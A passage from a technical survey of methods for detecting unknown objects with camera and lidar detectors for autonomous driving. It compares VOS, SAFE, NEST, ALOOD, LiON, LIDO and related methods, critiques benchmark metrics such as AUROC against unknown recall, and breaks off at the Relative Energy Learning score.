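Du and colleagues compared several sources of outliers for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a photo dataset with 20 everyday classes. When the unknown objects came from COCO, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.70%. Using the detector's own background boxes as outliers gave at most 77.26%, while using real outlier photographs gave 90.18%.

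### SAFE

Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (*SAFE*, 2022) leave the detector unchanged and train a small classifier to monitor it. The classifier's inputs are activations from four backbone layers that combine a residual connection with batch normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation rescales activations using the mean and variance of the training data. For a channel with a training mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 5 becomes 6, far outside the usual range.

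For each predicted box, SAFE takes the matching region from all four layers and pools it into one vector. The classifier also needs examples to treat as unknown. SAFE makes them by slightly altering each training image *x* in the direction that increases the detector's loss *J*:

*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇ₓ *J*)

Objects in the original images serve as known examples, and the same objects in the altered images serve as unknown ones.

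Wilson and colleagues compared SAFE with VOS and other scores on the benchmark that Du and colleagues built. The results below are for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, trained on the ten classes of the driving dataset BDD100K. The unknown objects come from COCO and OpenImages, two general photograph collections. FPR95 here is the share of detections in those photographs that are accepted as known.

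| Method | Retrains the detector | OpenImages FPR95 | COCO FPR95 | COCO AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 79.04 | 80.94 | 75.87 |
| Energy | No | 54.97 | 60.06 | 77.48 |
| Nearest neighbour | No | 44.50 | 47.28 | 87.45 |
| VOS | Yes | 35.54 | 44.27 | 86.87 |
| SAFE | No | 16.04 | 32.56 | 88.96 |

SAFE is easier than VOS to add to a finished detector, provided that the detector's backbone has suitable layers and the supplier gives access to them. However, SAFE's lead over VOS does not hold in every test. With PASCAL VOC as the known data and COCO as the unknown, SAFE's AUROC is 80.30%, well below the 88.70% of VOS, and their FPR95 values are almost equal.

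Some of the success on BDD100K may come from differences in image style, since the known boxes are from dashboard cameras and the unknown ones are from ordinary photographs. A tester could check this by scoring cars and pedestrians in COCO photographs. If they also score high, the detector is partly responding to which dataset an image comes from.

### Overlaps and empty images in the benchmark

The benchmark counts every box in its photographs of unknown objects as a wrong detection and every box in the known test set as a correct one. This works only if the photographs of unknown objects contain no known classes. Montoya and colleagues found 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and four with other known classes. Many of the tables had labels only for the food and cutlery on them. The benchmark penalized detectors that correctly boxed such a table and gave it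 a low OOD score.

The benchmark also leaves out photographs in which the detector finds nothing. Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K found nothing in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO ones. When it was trained on PASCAL VOC, the figures were 27% for OpenImages and 36% for COCO. Training the BDD100K detector with VOS reduced its OpenImages figure only from 59% to 54%.

A detector may draw boxes in an image without placing one on the unknown object. Montoya and colleagues show an image in which the detector misses the camels and reports a car that is not there. If the OOD score flags the false car, AUROC improves even though the system has still not detected the camels.

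A hypothetical test shows how misleading AUROC can be. Suppose the images with unknown objects contain 20 such objects, and the detector draws boxes around four of them and a shadow. The four objects score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the shadow scores 0.75. In other images, the detector draws ten boxes around known objects, of which one scores 0.5 and the rest score below 0.4.

Pairing the five boxes from the unknown photographs with the ten known ones gives 50 pairs. The detector orders 49 correctly, for an AUROC of 98%. But with a threshold of 0.6, it finds only three of the 20 unknown objects, gives one a known label and does not detect the other 16. Ranking those 16 below every known box would give an AUROC of 19.5% for all 20 objects.

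### Metrics that count ignored objects

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images and added metrics from open-set detection, which compare the boxes with labelled unknown objects. A box matches an object if their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Two equal squares offset sideways by a third of their width have an IoU of 0.5.

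Let *F* be the number of unknown objects found and labelled "unknown", *M* the number given a known label, and *I* the number ignored. *A* is the number of "unknown" boxes that match no labelled unknown object. The metrics are

Unknown recall = *F* / (*F* + *M* + *I*)

Unknown precision = *F* / (*F* + *A*)

Normalized open-set error = *M* / (*F* + *M* + *I*)

The invented test has an unknown recall of 15%, an unknown precision of 75% and a normalized open-set error of 5%. The detector draws no box around the remaining 80% of the objects. Older papers often report absolute open-set error, which is *M* itself, so a larger test set can make a detector look worse.

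These metrics depend on complete labels. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) relabelled an existing test set of about 900 images, which raised the number of labelled unknown objects from 433 to 1,853. With the original labels, flagging an unlabelled traffic cone would have lowered a detector's precision. AUROC on the older benchmark does not depend on labelled boxes, so Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of metric.

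### Near, far and farther objects

*FindMeIfYouCan* has 7,767 images, divided by how closely their objects resemble the known classes. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, the near split includes zebras, which resemble horses, as well as laptops, beds and foxes. Objects with no similar known class go into the far split. The "farther" split is for detectors trained on BDD100K, whose street scenes differ most from the test photographs.

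Montoya and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR (a real-time transformer), and the smallest version of YOLOv8 (a fast one-stage detector). They set each OOD threshold to accept 95% of known detections. The table gives percentages for the COCO splits, using one of the better scores for each network. The "no box" column is 100% minus unknown recall and open-set error.

| Network and split | Score | AUROC | Unknown recall | Open-set error | No box | Unknown precision |
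|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, near | GEN | 87.4 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 59.6 | 73.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, far | GEN | 84.5 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 80.3 | 65.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, farther | LaRD | 96.6 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 95.1 | 21.0 |
| YOLOv8, near | LaRD | 78.6 | 18.8 | 24.9 | 56.3 | 67.8 |
| YOLOv8, far | LaRD | 82.0 | 12.7 | 11.4 | 75.9 | 52.5 |
| YOLOv8, farther | LaRD | – | 4.8 | 0.1 | 95.1 | 31.1 |
| RT-DETR, near | Mahalanobis | 96.6 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 | 93.6 |
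| RT-DETR, far | Mahalanobis | 87.2 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| RT-DETR, farther | Mahalanobis | 99.1 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 74.8 | 33.0 |

GEN is an entropy-like score that sums √(*p*(1 − *p*)) over the classes. LaRD pools intermediate features for each box, much as SAFE does, but measures their distance from the training features instead of using a classifier trained on altered images.

The third row is a real example similar to the invented test. Faster R-CNN trained on driving images has an AUROC of 96.6%, yet it ignores about 95% of the unknown objects. About a fifth of the boxes it marks as unknown match a labelled unknown object, though some of the others may cover unlabelled objects.

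All three networks ignore far objects more often than near ones. In image classification, near classes are usually harder to detect as unknown than far ones. Montoya and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a detector also has to locate the object, and a zebra looks enough like a horse for the detector to draw a box around it.

They also conclude that near objects are more easily mistaken for known classes, because open-set error falls with distance. But open-set error is a share of all unknown objects, including ignored ones, so it also falls when the detector draws fewer boxes. For Faster R-CNN with GEN, it drops from 14.3% to 8.7% and then 2.0%, while the share of boxed unknown objects with a known label is 35%, 44% and 40%, so most of the fall comes from missing boxes. YOLOv8 fits the conclusion better, since 57% of boxed near unknown objects and 47% of boxed far ones keep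 a known label.

RT-DETR is an exception on the farther split, where it finds a quarter of the COCO objects. Montoya and colleagues started from a copy already trained on COCO, in which many of these "unknown" objects were labeled, so the result may overstate how well it would find something new. Its unknown recall is 14.9% on the OpenImages part of that split.

Changing the OOD score has almost no effect on how many objects are ignored. On the near COCO split, Faster R-CNN's unknown recall and open-set error total 40% to 45% for every score tested. No score was best for every network. Energy found 24.8% of the near objects with Faster R-CNN and none with RT-DETR, whereas Mahalanobis distance found 0.2% with Faster R-CNN and 22.8% with RT-DETR.

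VOS shows that AUROC can rise without a similar rise in unknown recall. Compared with the energy score on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, VOS raised AUROC on the near COCO split from 86.5% to 90.0%, but unknown recall stayed at about 25%. On the farther COCO split, recall rose from 3.0% to 4.7%.

### Recovering boxes for ignored objects

As Montoya and colleagues suggest, the simplest way to get more boxes is to lower the confidence cut-off. This also lets through more boxes on background, which the OOD score then has to separate from boxes on objects.

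Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced where a detector loses unknown objects. They trained it on 20 COCO classes and followed 15,704 objects from the other classes through each stage. The detector located most of the objects, with candidate boxes covering 67.3% of them. It gave all of these located objects a known label because it could assign only known classes. It labelled trucks "car" in 66% of cases.

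Adding a "not known" output corrected nearly all of those labels, but the detector then found only 0.52% of the unknown objects. It keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and boxes on background displaced those on unknown objects. The median "not known" probability was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects, probably because unknown objects often resemble a known class and background does not.

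*NEST* fixes this with a ranker that predicts how well each box fits an object, whatever its class. Let *r*_i be the ranker's score for box *i*, and IoU_i the best overlap of that box with any labelled object. Training minimises the average of

|*r*_i − IoU_i|

over boxes whose overlap exceeds a set minimum. Leaving out the other boxes matters because unknown objects have no labels in the training images. A perfect box around one would have an overlap near zero, and the ranker would learn to score it low.

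Choosing the 100 boxes with the ranker raised unknown recall to 43.5%, while mAP on known classes stayed within a point of the original detector's. The best earlier open-world detector in the comparison reached 24.6% unknown recall. Part of the gain comes from reporting more unknown boxes, but with the same number as each competitor, *NEST* still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects.

*Knowing the Unknown* (2026) limits each image to 100 boxes because a detector can raise its recall of unknown objects just by drawing more. That limit is still high for a vehicle, which could not brake for dozens of doubtful boxes in every frame. *NEST*'s 43.5% recall is not comparable with the figures in *FindMeIfYouCan*, because the detector there first discards low-confidence boxes.

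Zhang, Lu and Betz recover unknown objects without retraining the detector. Their method, NAN-SPOT, starts by scoring each box: it divides the sum of the absolute values of the box's features by the number of positive features. The vector (4, 0, 2, 0) scores 3 and (2, 1, 2, 1) scores 1.5, although both sum to 6. Higher scores tend to indicate an object, known or unknown, though small fragments and boxes at the image edge can also score high.

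A small classifier therefore combines this number with the detector's confidence and the box's size and position. It trains in minutes on about 400 images, but the images need labels for both known and unknown objects. Zhang, Lu and Betz measured the distance between the score distributions for background and for unknown objects as the average shift needed to turn one into the other. The distance was 0.126 for the detector's confidence and 0.538 for the classifier's output.

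NAN-SPOT reports an unknown object when the detector's confidence is low and the classifier's output is high. If the detector confidently labels a moose as a known class, NAN-SPOT keeps that label, so a builder would still need a method such as VOS or SAFE to reject it.

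## Finding unknown objects with lidar object detectors

Lidar object detectors, like camera detectors, are normally closed-set, but they have less information to use because lidar records no colour and may return only a few points from a distant object.

### From points to boxes

Each lidar point has three coordinates and an intensity, which measures how strongly the surface reflected the laser pulse. A typical detector turns the points into boxes in four steps:

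1. Divide the space around the vehicle into small cells (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars) and compute features from the points in each.
2. Flatten these features into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid seen from above.
3. Run a convolutional network over the map to find places that probably contain an object of a known class.
4. At each of these places, predict a box with a centre, length, width, height and heading, along with a class and a confidence, and discard boxes below a cut-off.

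PointPillars and CenterPoint appear in most of the research. PointPillars compares each location on the feature map with preset boxes. CenterPoint, which has a voxel and a pillar version, looks for the centres of objects and predicts each box's size and heading from the features there (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026, *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*). An OOD detector can use the same features, since the map has a feature vector at the centre of every box.

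These features can contain less information about distant objects because fewer laser beams hit them. If neighbouring beams are 1.3 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them is 23 cm at 10 metres and 1.1 metres at 50 metres. Two or three beams would therefore hit an object half a metre high at 10 metres, but at most one would hit it at 50 metres.

The main cues lidar provides for recognising unknown objects are shape and size. *3DOS* (2022), a benchmark of objects sampled as point clouds, gives the example of a dishwasher and a microwave, which are hard to tell apart without colour, texture or scale. Lidar on a vehicle measures scale, so it could distinguish them. But a cardboard box and a concrete block of the same dimensions would differ only in the intensity of their lidar returns.

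### Image methods on KITTI

A detector's background class includes every object outside the known classes, so strictly nothing would be OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines novelty relative to the classes that the detector is supposed to box. A bike rack counts as OOD if the detector boxes it as a pedestrian, even if the training scans contained bike racks. The paper's PointPillars detector boxed a bike rack and a signboard as pedestrians, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.74. Either mistake could make a vehicle brake hard for no reason.

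Huang and colleagues trained the detector on 3,712 scans from KITTI, a driving dataset, to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They then inserted OOD objects into other KITTI scans, taking the objects from four sources:

- the Carla driving simulator
- objects that the KITTI benchmark ignores
- KITTI background objects that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, such as signs, bike racks and potted plants
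- motorcycles, scooters, diggers and excavators from the Waymo driving dataset

Each object was placed in a random direction but at its original distance from the sensor, so that its point density stayed plausible. Huang and colleagues used an object only if the detector drew a box around it with a confidence above 0.3. They adapted the image methods by taking one feature vector per box instead of the features of the whole scan. The table shows AUROC in percent.

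| Score | All | Carla | KITTI ignored | KITTI mistakes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 89.95 | 96.04 | 95.58 | 82.84 | 83.18 |
| Predictive entropy | 83.49 | 85.34 | 78.65 | 86.92 | 80.64 |
| Mutual information | 60.48 | 45.04 | 52.09 | 70.62 | 67.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.77 | 88.34 | 86.25 | 72.48 | 88.30 |
| Normalizing flow | 90.28 | 93.63 | 85.81 | 91.71 | 85.44 |

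Softmax and the normalizing flow perform almost equally well overall, but softmax is ten points better on KITTI's ignored objects and the flow is nine points better on the detector's own mistakes. Mahalanobis distance is the best score for the Waymo objects but does badly on the detector's mistakes. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of objects in the test, and a builder cannot match that mix to the unknown objects a vehicle will meet. Huang and colleagues suggest combining several scores but leave that to future work.

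Mutual information does worse than chance on the simulated objects. The dropout passes disagreed less about them than about real cars and pedestrians.

### Training on stretched and shrunken objects

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, train a small classifier to recognise unknown objects, using distorted known objects as examples. They pick half of the labelled objects with at least five points and scale the length, width and height of each by separate factors. Each factor has an 80% chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.5 and a 20% chance of lying between 1.5 and 3. With factors of 0.3, 0.4 and 2, a car 4.5 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high becomes a column 1.35 metres long, 0.72 metres wide and 3 metres high.

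The object detector, CenterPoint, stays frozen. For each object, the classifier receives the 512 features at the centre of the box, the box's position and dimensions, and the class logits, so it can detect mismatches such as an object labelled a pedestrian but two metres wide. During training, the classifier uses the distorted objects' true positions instead of predicted boxes, because CenterPoint fails to box most of them. On the road, it can only assess objects that CenterPoint has boxed. The classifier adds about two milliseconds of processing time per scan.

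Kösel and colleagues also tried features from early layers, like those SAFE uses in camera detectors. These gave an AP of 9.7%, compared with 24.7% for the features just before CenterPoint's output.

Rescaling imitates unknown objects only crudely. Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) compared it with several alternatives in *HD-OOD3D*. They used Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with denser scans, and treated 11 rare classes as unknown, including dogs, strollers, wheelchairs, motorcycles and school buses. They trained a similar classifier on each type of imitation and tested it on real objects from those 11 classes.

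| Stand-in for unknown objects | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects' features with random noise added | 66.5 | 3.7 |
| Furniture and other objects from 3D models | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Blends of two known objects | 72.1 | 7.4 |
| Rescaled known objects | 77.2 | 6.3 |
| Five most confident unmatched boxes per scan | 81.9 | 8.8 |
| Real unknown objects, with labels | 86.8 | 20.0 |

The fifth row is the paper's own method, which treats the five most confident boxes that overlap no labelled known object as unknown. The training scans contain unlabelled dogs and strollers, so some of those boxes probably cover classes that are also in the test. This makes the result weaker evidence of how well the method detects completely new objects. The last row is a reference point, since nobody could label every unknown object in advance, and even its AP is only 20%.

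### Comparing detections with text

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) trains only on known objects, without stand-ins for unknown ones. It describes each labelled object in a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", sometimes adding its position, dimensions and heading, and CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into a vector. A small network learns to convert CenterPoint's features for the object, together with its box, into a vector close to the sentence's.

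At run time, the system compares each detection's vector **v** with stored vectors **t**_i for the ten known class names. With the sign reversed, the OOD score is

*s* = −‖**v**‖ max_i cos(**v**, **t**_i)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose a car's vector has length 10 and a cosine of 0.8 with the sentence for "car", while a hay bale's vector has length 5 and its highest cosine with any sentence is 0.6. Multiplying length by cosine and negating the result gives scores of −8 and −3. Without the length, the scores would be −0.8 and −0.6. Kösel and colleagues found that leaving out the length made the scores of known and unknown objects overlap much more.

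Both methods use the same test, built from nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. nuScenes labels nine kinds of object that its detection benchmark leaves out, including animals, debris, strollers, bicycle racks and police vehicles. Kösel and colleagues treat these as unknown and remove every training scene that contains one, because CenterPoint would otherwise learn to ignore them as background. This removes about 35% of the training data but lowers CenterPoint's mAP on known classes only from 55.6% to 54.1%.

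The last column of the results below gives the share of boxed unknown objects that are mistaken for known ones when the threshold accepts 95% of known objects.

| CenterPoint version | Score | AUROC | AP | Unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Maximum softmax | 88.87 | 13.74 | 44.60 |
| Voxel | Energy | 82.15 | 5.27 | 73.80 |
| Voxel | Rescaling | 88.96 | 24.68 | 36.96 |
| Voxel | ALOOD | 90.15 | 21.52 | 37.26 |
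| Pillar | Maximum softmax | 90.44 | 19.26 | 45.99 |
| Pillar | Energy | 78.76 | 5.72 | 89.17 |
| Pillar | Rescaling | 84.17 | 10.17 | 66.74 |
| Pillar | ALOOD | 91.18 | 24.66 | 38.78 |

Plain softmax is hard to beat on AUROC. The rescaling method clearly improves the other two measures with the voxel detector, but it does worse than softmax on all three with the pillar detector. ALOOD beats softmax with both detectors, so it looks like the safer choice for someone building with another version of CenterPoint.

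Much of ALOOD's gain comes from the box's position and dimensions. Without them as input, the share of unknown objects it accepts with the voxel detector rises from 37.3% to 46.4%, which is slightly worse than softmax. Language's contribution is harder to judge because the published comparisons change the wording of the sentences but never replace them with ordinary class labels.

Energy does much worse than softmax here, the reverse of most camera results, possibly because a distant car with few points also produces small logits and so gets an energy score similar to an unknown object's. The normalizing flow, which had the highest overall AUROC in Huang and colleagues' test, averaged only 67% with the voxel detector, and its results varied widely between training runs. The two tests differ in detector, dataset and type of unknown object, so the flow's weaker result could be due to the method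 itself or to the change of test.

### Inserted objects and held-out classes

Inserting objects lets a tester use anything for which lidar points exist, including simulated objects, but it makes the scans less realistic. A real solid object blocks the laser beams and leaves a gap in the scan behind it, whereas an inserted object leaves the points behind it in place. The intensities of its points may also differ from those around it. Kösel and colleagues argue that a detector could use these differences to recognize inserted objects. Huang and colleagues had already noted that their detector saw objects pasted without gaps during training, which weakens the objection about gaps but not the one about intensity.

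Their insertion test also excludes, by design, every object that the detector misses or boxes with low confidence. Two detectors would therefore be tested on different objects, and their scores would not be directly comparable. The test also contains no unusual members of known classes, such as the paper's example of a cyclist carrying a dog on his back.

Holding out rare classes keeps the scans real but limits the unknown objects to those the dataset's annotators chose to label. Of the 4,513 unknown objects in the nuScenes validation scans, 74% are things that people push or pull, such as wheelbarrows, and 14% are debris. There are no wheelchairs and only 37 animals, so a detector could miss every animal with almost no effect on its score. Some earlier tests were even narrower. Soum-Fontez and colleagues note that one held out only KITTI's vans and trucks, which are vehicles like the cars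 the detector was trained on.

The nuScenes test scores a box only if its centre lies within half a metre of a labelled object's centre, so it excludes a box on an unlabelled signboard. False pedestrians of this kind were the main concern of Huang and colleagues. *LS-VOS* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2023) addresses such false boxes directly, using virtual outliers generated by an autoencoder. An insertion test and a held-out test therefore cover partly different errors, and a builder has reason to run both.

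Unknown objects without a matching box drop out too. Soum-Fontez and colleagues found that CenterPoint had a matching box for only 12.9% of the unknown objects in nuScenes and 24.1% of those in Argoverse 2. They then varied the matching rules on Argoverse 2 while using the same novelty classifier:

| Confidence cut-off | Maximum distance between centres | Unknown objects matched | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
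| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 93.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 11.7% | 91.4% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 m | 26.2% | 88.6% |

The strictest rules give the best AUROC because they leave out the most unknown objects. Published AUROC figures for lidar boxes are comparable only if the cut-off, the matching distance and the share of matched objects are also known. The choice of scans also affects scores. Testing only on scans that contain an unknown object, instead of all scans, raised AP from 12.6% to 20.0%.

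A third option is to label more objects in existing scans. *OpenAD* (2024) does this for 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets, adding 3D boxes for 6,597 objects that the original annotators had left out, such as open manhole covers, tangled wires and bicycles hanging from the backs of cars. The added and common objects together span 206 categories. This approach needs no pasted objects and isn't limited to a short list of rare classes, but the five datasets use different lidars, so testing a detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on also changes the sensor.

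### Scoring danger instead of novelty

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, argue that a vehicle has to avoid a barrel in its lane whether or not it recognises the barrel. Their detector has only two classes, "harmful" and "harmless", and both apply to familiar and unfamiliar objects. The label depends on a danger zone in front of the vehicle, which turns with the steering angle and has a length in metres of

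*length* = 2 × *speed* + *minimum safe distance*

with speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s and a minimum distance of 5 metres, the zone is 25 metres long. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside. The detector receives the speed and steering angle but not the zone, and learns to reproduce the labels.

Taha and colleagues trained and tested it in Carla, using BEVFusion, a network that combines camera and lidar features in one bird's-eye-view map. The test scenes included 11 kinds of object absent from training, such as barrels, hay bales and mailboxes. For harmful objects of these kinds, mAP was 0.65, compared with 0.79 for harmful objects in validation scenes without new kinds. For harmless objects of the new kinds it was 0.35, largely because the calculation counts every box on unlabelled background as a false detection of an unseen object. Without those boxes, mAP is 0.73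 for the harmless unseen objects and 0.71 for the harmful ones.

This method finds obstacles of any kind but does not detect novelty. A car and a hay bale in the lane get the same label, so the planning software gets no indication that the hay bale is unfamiliar. A system with an accurate box can also use simple geometry to check whether the box overlaps the zone. Boxing an unfamiliar object at all is harder, and the results suggest that the detector often does so. But its training data included about 124,000 labelled static objects from the same simulator, and Taha and colleagues did not test an ordinary detector on the same scenes. The zone also does not account for how other things move, so a child running towards the lane is labelled "harmless" until they enter it.

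### Using camera and lidar together

Lidar measures position and shape directly, while a camera adds colour and texture at much higher resolution (*Multimodal 3D Object Detection on Unseen Domains*, 2024). Combining the two sensors helps detect known classes. *DeepFusion* (Drews, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports benefits for detecting cars up to 225 metres away. Deniz and Koçyiğit check each lidar box against camera masks from SAM3, a version of Segment Anything that finds objects named in text. If the cameras show no object of the same class in the same place, their rule can lower the box's confidence. This raised mAP on the ten nuScenes classes from 0.596 to 0.630, about half the gain achieved by a network trained on both sensors.

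The same rule could cause a system to miss unknown objects. If a lidar detector draws a box around a hay bale and labels it a car, the cameras will probably show no car there, and lowering the confidence may remove the only box around the bale. A system could instead report the disagreement as a possible unknown object, but Deniz and Koçyiğit did not test this.

The most direct attempt to use both sensors on unknown objects is a pipeline from Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving*. It has four steps:

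1. Find the road in the camera image and keep the lidar points that stand on it.
2. Group nearby points into clusters of at least 30.
3. Discard a cluster if at least half of its points lie inside a CenterPoint box.
4. Cut the matching patch out of the camera image and compare it with 16 familiar class names using CLIP. Report an unknown object if no name gets a probability above 0.25.

Clustering doesn't require a list of classes, so the pipeline can find objects that CenterPoint misses, such as the dumpster in one example. But the 30-point minimum excludes many small or distant objects.

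In this design, the camera can only cancel alarms raised by the lidar. In one scene, the lidar steps flagged smoke that was not visible in the image, and CLIP cancelled the alarm, probably correctly. In another, they flagged a large box on the road, but CLIP classified it as a truck, so the pipeline missed it. The pipeline could miss an obstacle hidden from the camera by darkness in the same way. Bogdoll and colleagues had no labels for unknown objects in their Waymo scans, so they give examples of successes and failures but do not report how often each occurs.

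Disagreement between sensors may be a sign of novelty. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, credit earlier work with showing that this disagreement is important. Their method swaps some camera features with lidar features during training and trains the network to make uncertain predictions on the mixture. It scores lidar points and does not produce bounding boxes.

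None of these studies counts how many unknown objects lidar finds and the camera misses, or the reverse. Separate recall figures would not provide these counts. If a camera detector finds 40 of 100 unknown objects and a lidar detector finds 50, together they could find anywhere from 50 to 90. A proper test would run both detectors on the same labelled objects, with the same number of false alarms, and count the objects found by both, by each alone and by neither. A team could run this test on *OpenAD*, which has camera images, lidar scans and boxes for uncommon objects.

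## Marking unknown points in lidar scans

Lidar object detectors draw no box around most unknown objects, so those objects get no score. A lidar segmentation network can avoid this problem by scoring every point. But unknown objects are hard to pick out because they contribute so few points. A scan may contain 100,000 points, with only a few dozen from a bucket on the road. A method that wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary points as unknown produces about 1,000 false positives, far more points than the bucket has.

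### The STU dataset

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, introduced a public test set of real road hazards with a label for every lidar point. Their car carried eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. They recorded 70 sequences with unknown objects, two of which show objects that were already lying on public roads. For the other 68, the team placed buckets, chairs, ladders, stuffed animals and similar items on quiet streets and drove past at up to 50 km/h. Nineteen sequences are for validation, and 51 form a test set with hidden labels.

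The STU team checked the miscellaneous classes of the training data and chose objects that do not appear there. STU marks each point as known, unknown or unlabelled. Scoring ignores the unlabelled points, which belong to things such as parking meters and lamps that appear in the training scans without a class of their own.

Scoring also stops at 50 metres because the labels end there in SemanticKITTI, which gives every point in the KITTI scans a class and is the main training set for STU. Objects with fewer than five points are not scored. Most of the objects are less than a metre tall and average fewer than 50 points. The 128 beams span 45 degrees, so about five hit a 30 cm high bucket at 10 metres, and at most one hits it at 50 metres.

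### Camera methods on lidar points

Nekrasov and colleagues adapted several camera methods to Mask4Former-3D, a lidar counterpart of Mask2Former. On the test set, an ensemble of three networks did best, with an AP of 5.17% and an FPR95 of 58.05%. The maximum logit reached an AP of 0.95%, RbA 0.81% and Monte Carlo dropout 0.11%. Unknown points make up about 0.08% of the points labelled known or unknown, so random scores would give an AP of about 0.08%, which dropout barely exceeds.

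The ensemble does better than plain softmax on lidar scans, although ensembles did much worse on camera images of road obstacles. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that each lidar network is highly confident in its wrong labels, so disagreement between networks is one of the few remaining signs of an error. In one scan, for example, the network labels a chair on the road "other vehicle" with a high maximum logit.

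The ensemble's AP fell with distance, from 8.49% for points between 10 and 20 metres away to 0.38% between 30 and 40 metres and 0.03% beyond 40 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h is just over two seconds from a point 30 metres away.

As a control, Nekrasov and colleagues ran camera networks on the front camera's images and scored the lidar points within that camera's view. RbA reached an AP of 37.12% on the validation sequences, compared with 6.94% for the lidar ensemble on complete scans. The two tests cover different areas, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that colour and texture help a lot. The camera networks still had FPR95 values between 62% and 78%, partly because parking areas and the backs of traffic signs count as known in SemanticKITTI but have no label in Cityscapes.

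A simpler idea is to remove the road surface and treat whatever stands on it as an obstacle. Nekrasov and colleagues tried this with Patchwork++, a ground-removal program. It worked at short range, but farther away and on uneven roads it left patches of ground behind or removed objects along with the road.

### Resized objects and inserted models

Most scores fail when the network is confidently wrong, so several teams have instead trained lidar networks on artificial unknown objects. Cen, Yun and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, REAL, in *Open-world Semantic Segmentation for LIDAR Point Clouds*. REAL adds extra outputs for an "unknown" class and trains them on known objects resized to between 0.25 and 0.5 times or between 1.5 and 3 times their original size. A second loss term trains the network to rank "unknown" just behind the correct class for every ordinary point.

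Resizing an object changes the spacing of its points. A car shrunk to a third of its size keeps all its points on a ninth of the surface, so they are nine times as dense as on a real object at that distance. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiON* that a network could learn to recognise the artificial objects by density alone. They also found that removing REAL's second loss term, which raised the "unknown" probability of ordinary points, increased AP from 20.00% to 26.68%.

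LiON adds objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models in 3,135 categories. It places each model on the ground at a random distance and finds the laser beams that would hit it. It then shortens those beams' measured distances so the beams end on the model's surface. The new object therefore has realistic point spacing and hides whatever is behind it. LiON trains on these objects and on resized ones with a loss much like PEBAL's and the same energy limits, −12 for known points and −6 for resized outliers.

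With the SemanticKITTI class "other vehicle" as the unknown, LiON reached an AP of 44.68%, compared with 20.08% for REAL. Most of the gain comes from training on resized objects. In an ablation by Xu and colleagues, resized objects alone gave an AP of 41.82%, realistic ShapeNet objects alone gave 29.14%, and both together gave 43.69%. A resized car looks much like some other kind of vehicle, so this test suits resizing unusually well and is weak evidence of how well LiON would detect objects such as buckets and ladders.

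### Training on known classes only

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, avoid artificial unknowns altogether. Their network, LIDO, learns an average feature vector for each known class and pulls the points of that class towards it. A second output layer learns to give known points long feature vectors, with a squared length of at least 5. Its score is

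*s* = max(0, 1 − ‖**f**‖² / 5)

A point whose vector has a squared length of 1 scores 0.8, and any point with a squared length above 5 scores zero. LIDO averages this length score with a score that combines entropy and the distance to the nearest class average. The length score alone has an FPR95 of 100% on the STU validation set, probably because more than 5% of the unknown points also score zero, so catching 95% of them means flagging every point.

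On the STU test set, LIDO has an AP of 14.99% and an FPR95 of 34.29%, both clearly better than the ensemble's. It takes 38 milliseconds per scan on an A40 graphics processor, compared with 861 for three Mask4Former-3D networks run in turn. STU's lidar completes a scan every 100 milliseconds. But LIDO is less accurate on known classes. Mosco and colleagues found that mIoU fell from 65.0% to 61.3% on modified SemanticKITTI scans and from 72.8% to 60.6% on modified nuScenes scans, which have only 32 beams.

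### Paired logits

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the network two logits for each known class. The positive logit *f*⁺_k is evidence for class *k*, and the negative logit *f*⁻_k is evidence that the point is unknown. The Relative Energy Learning (REL) score compares the two groups:

*r* = log [Σ_k exp(*f*⁻_k) / Σ_k exp(*f*⁺_k)]

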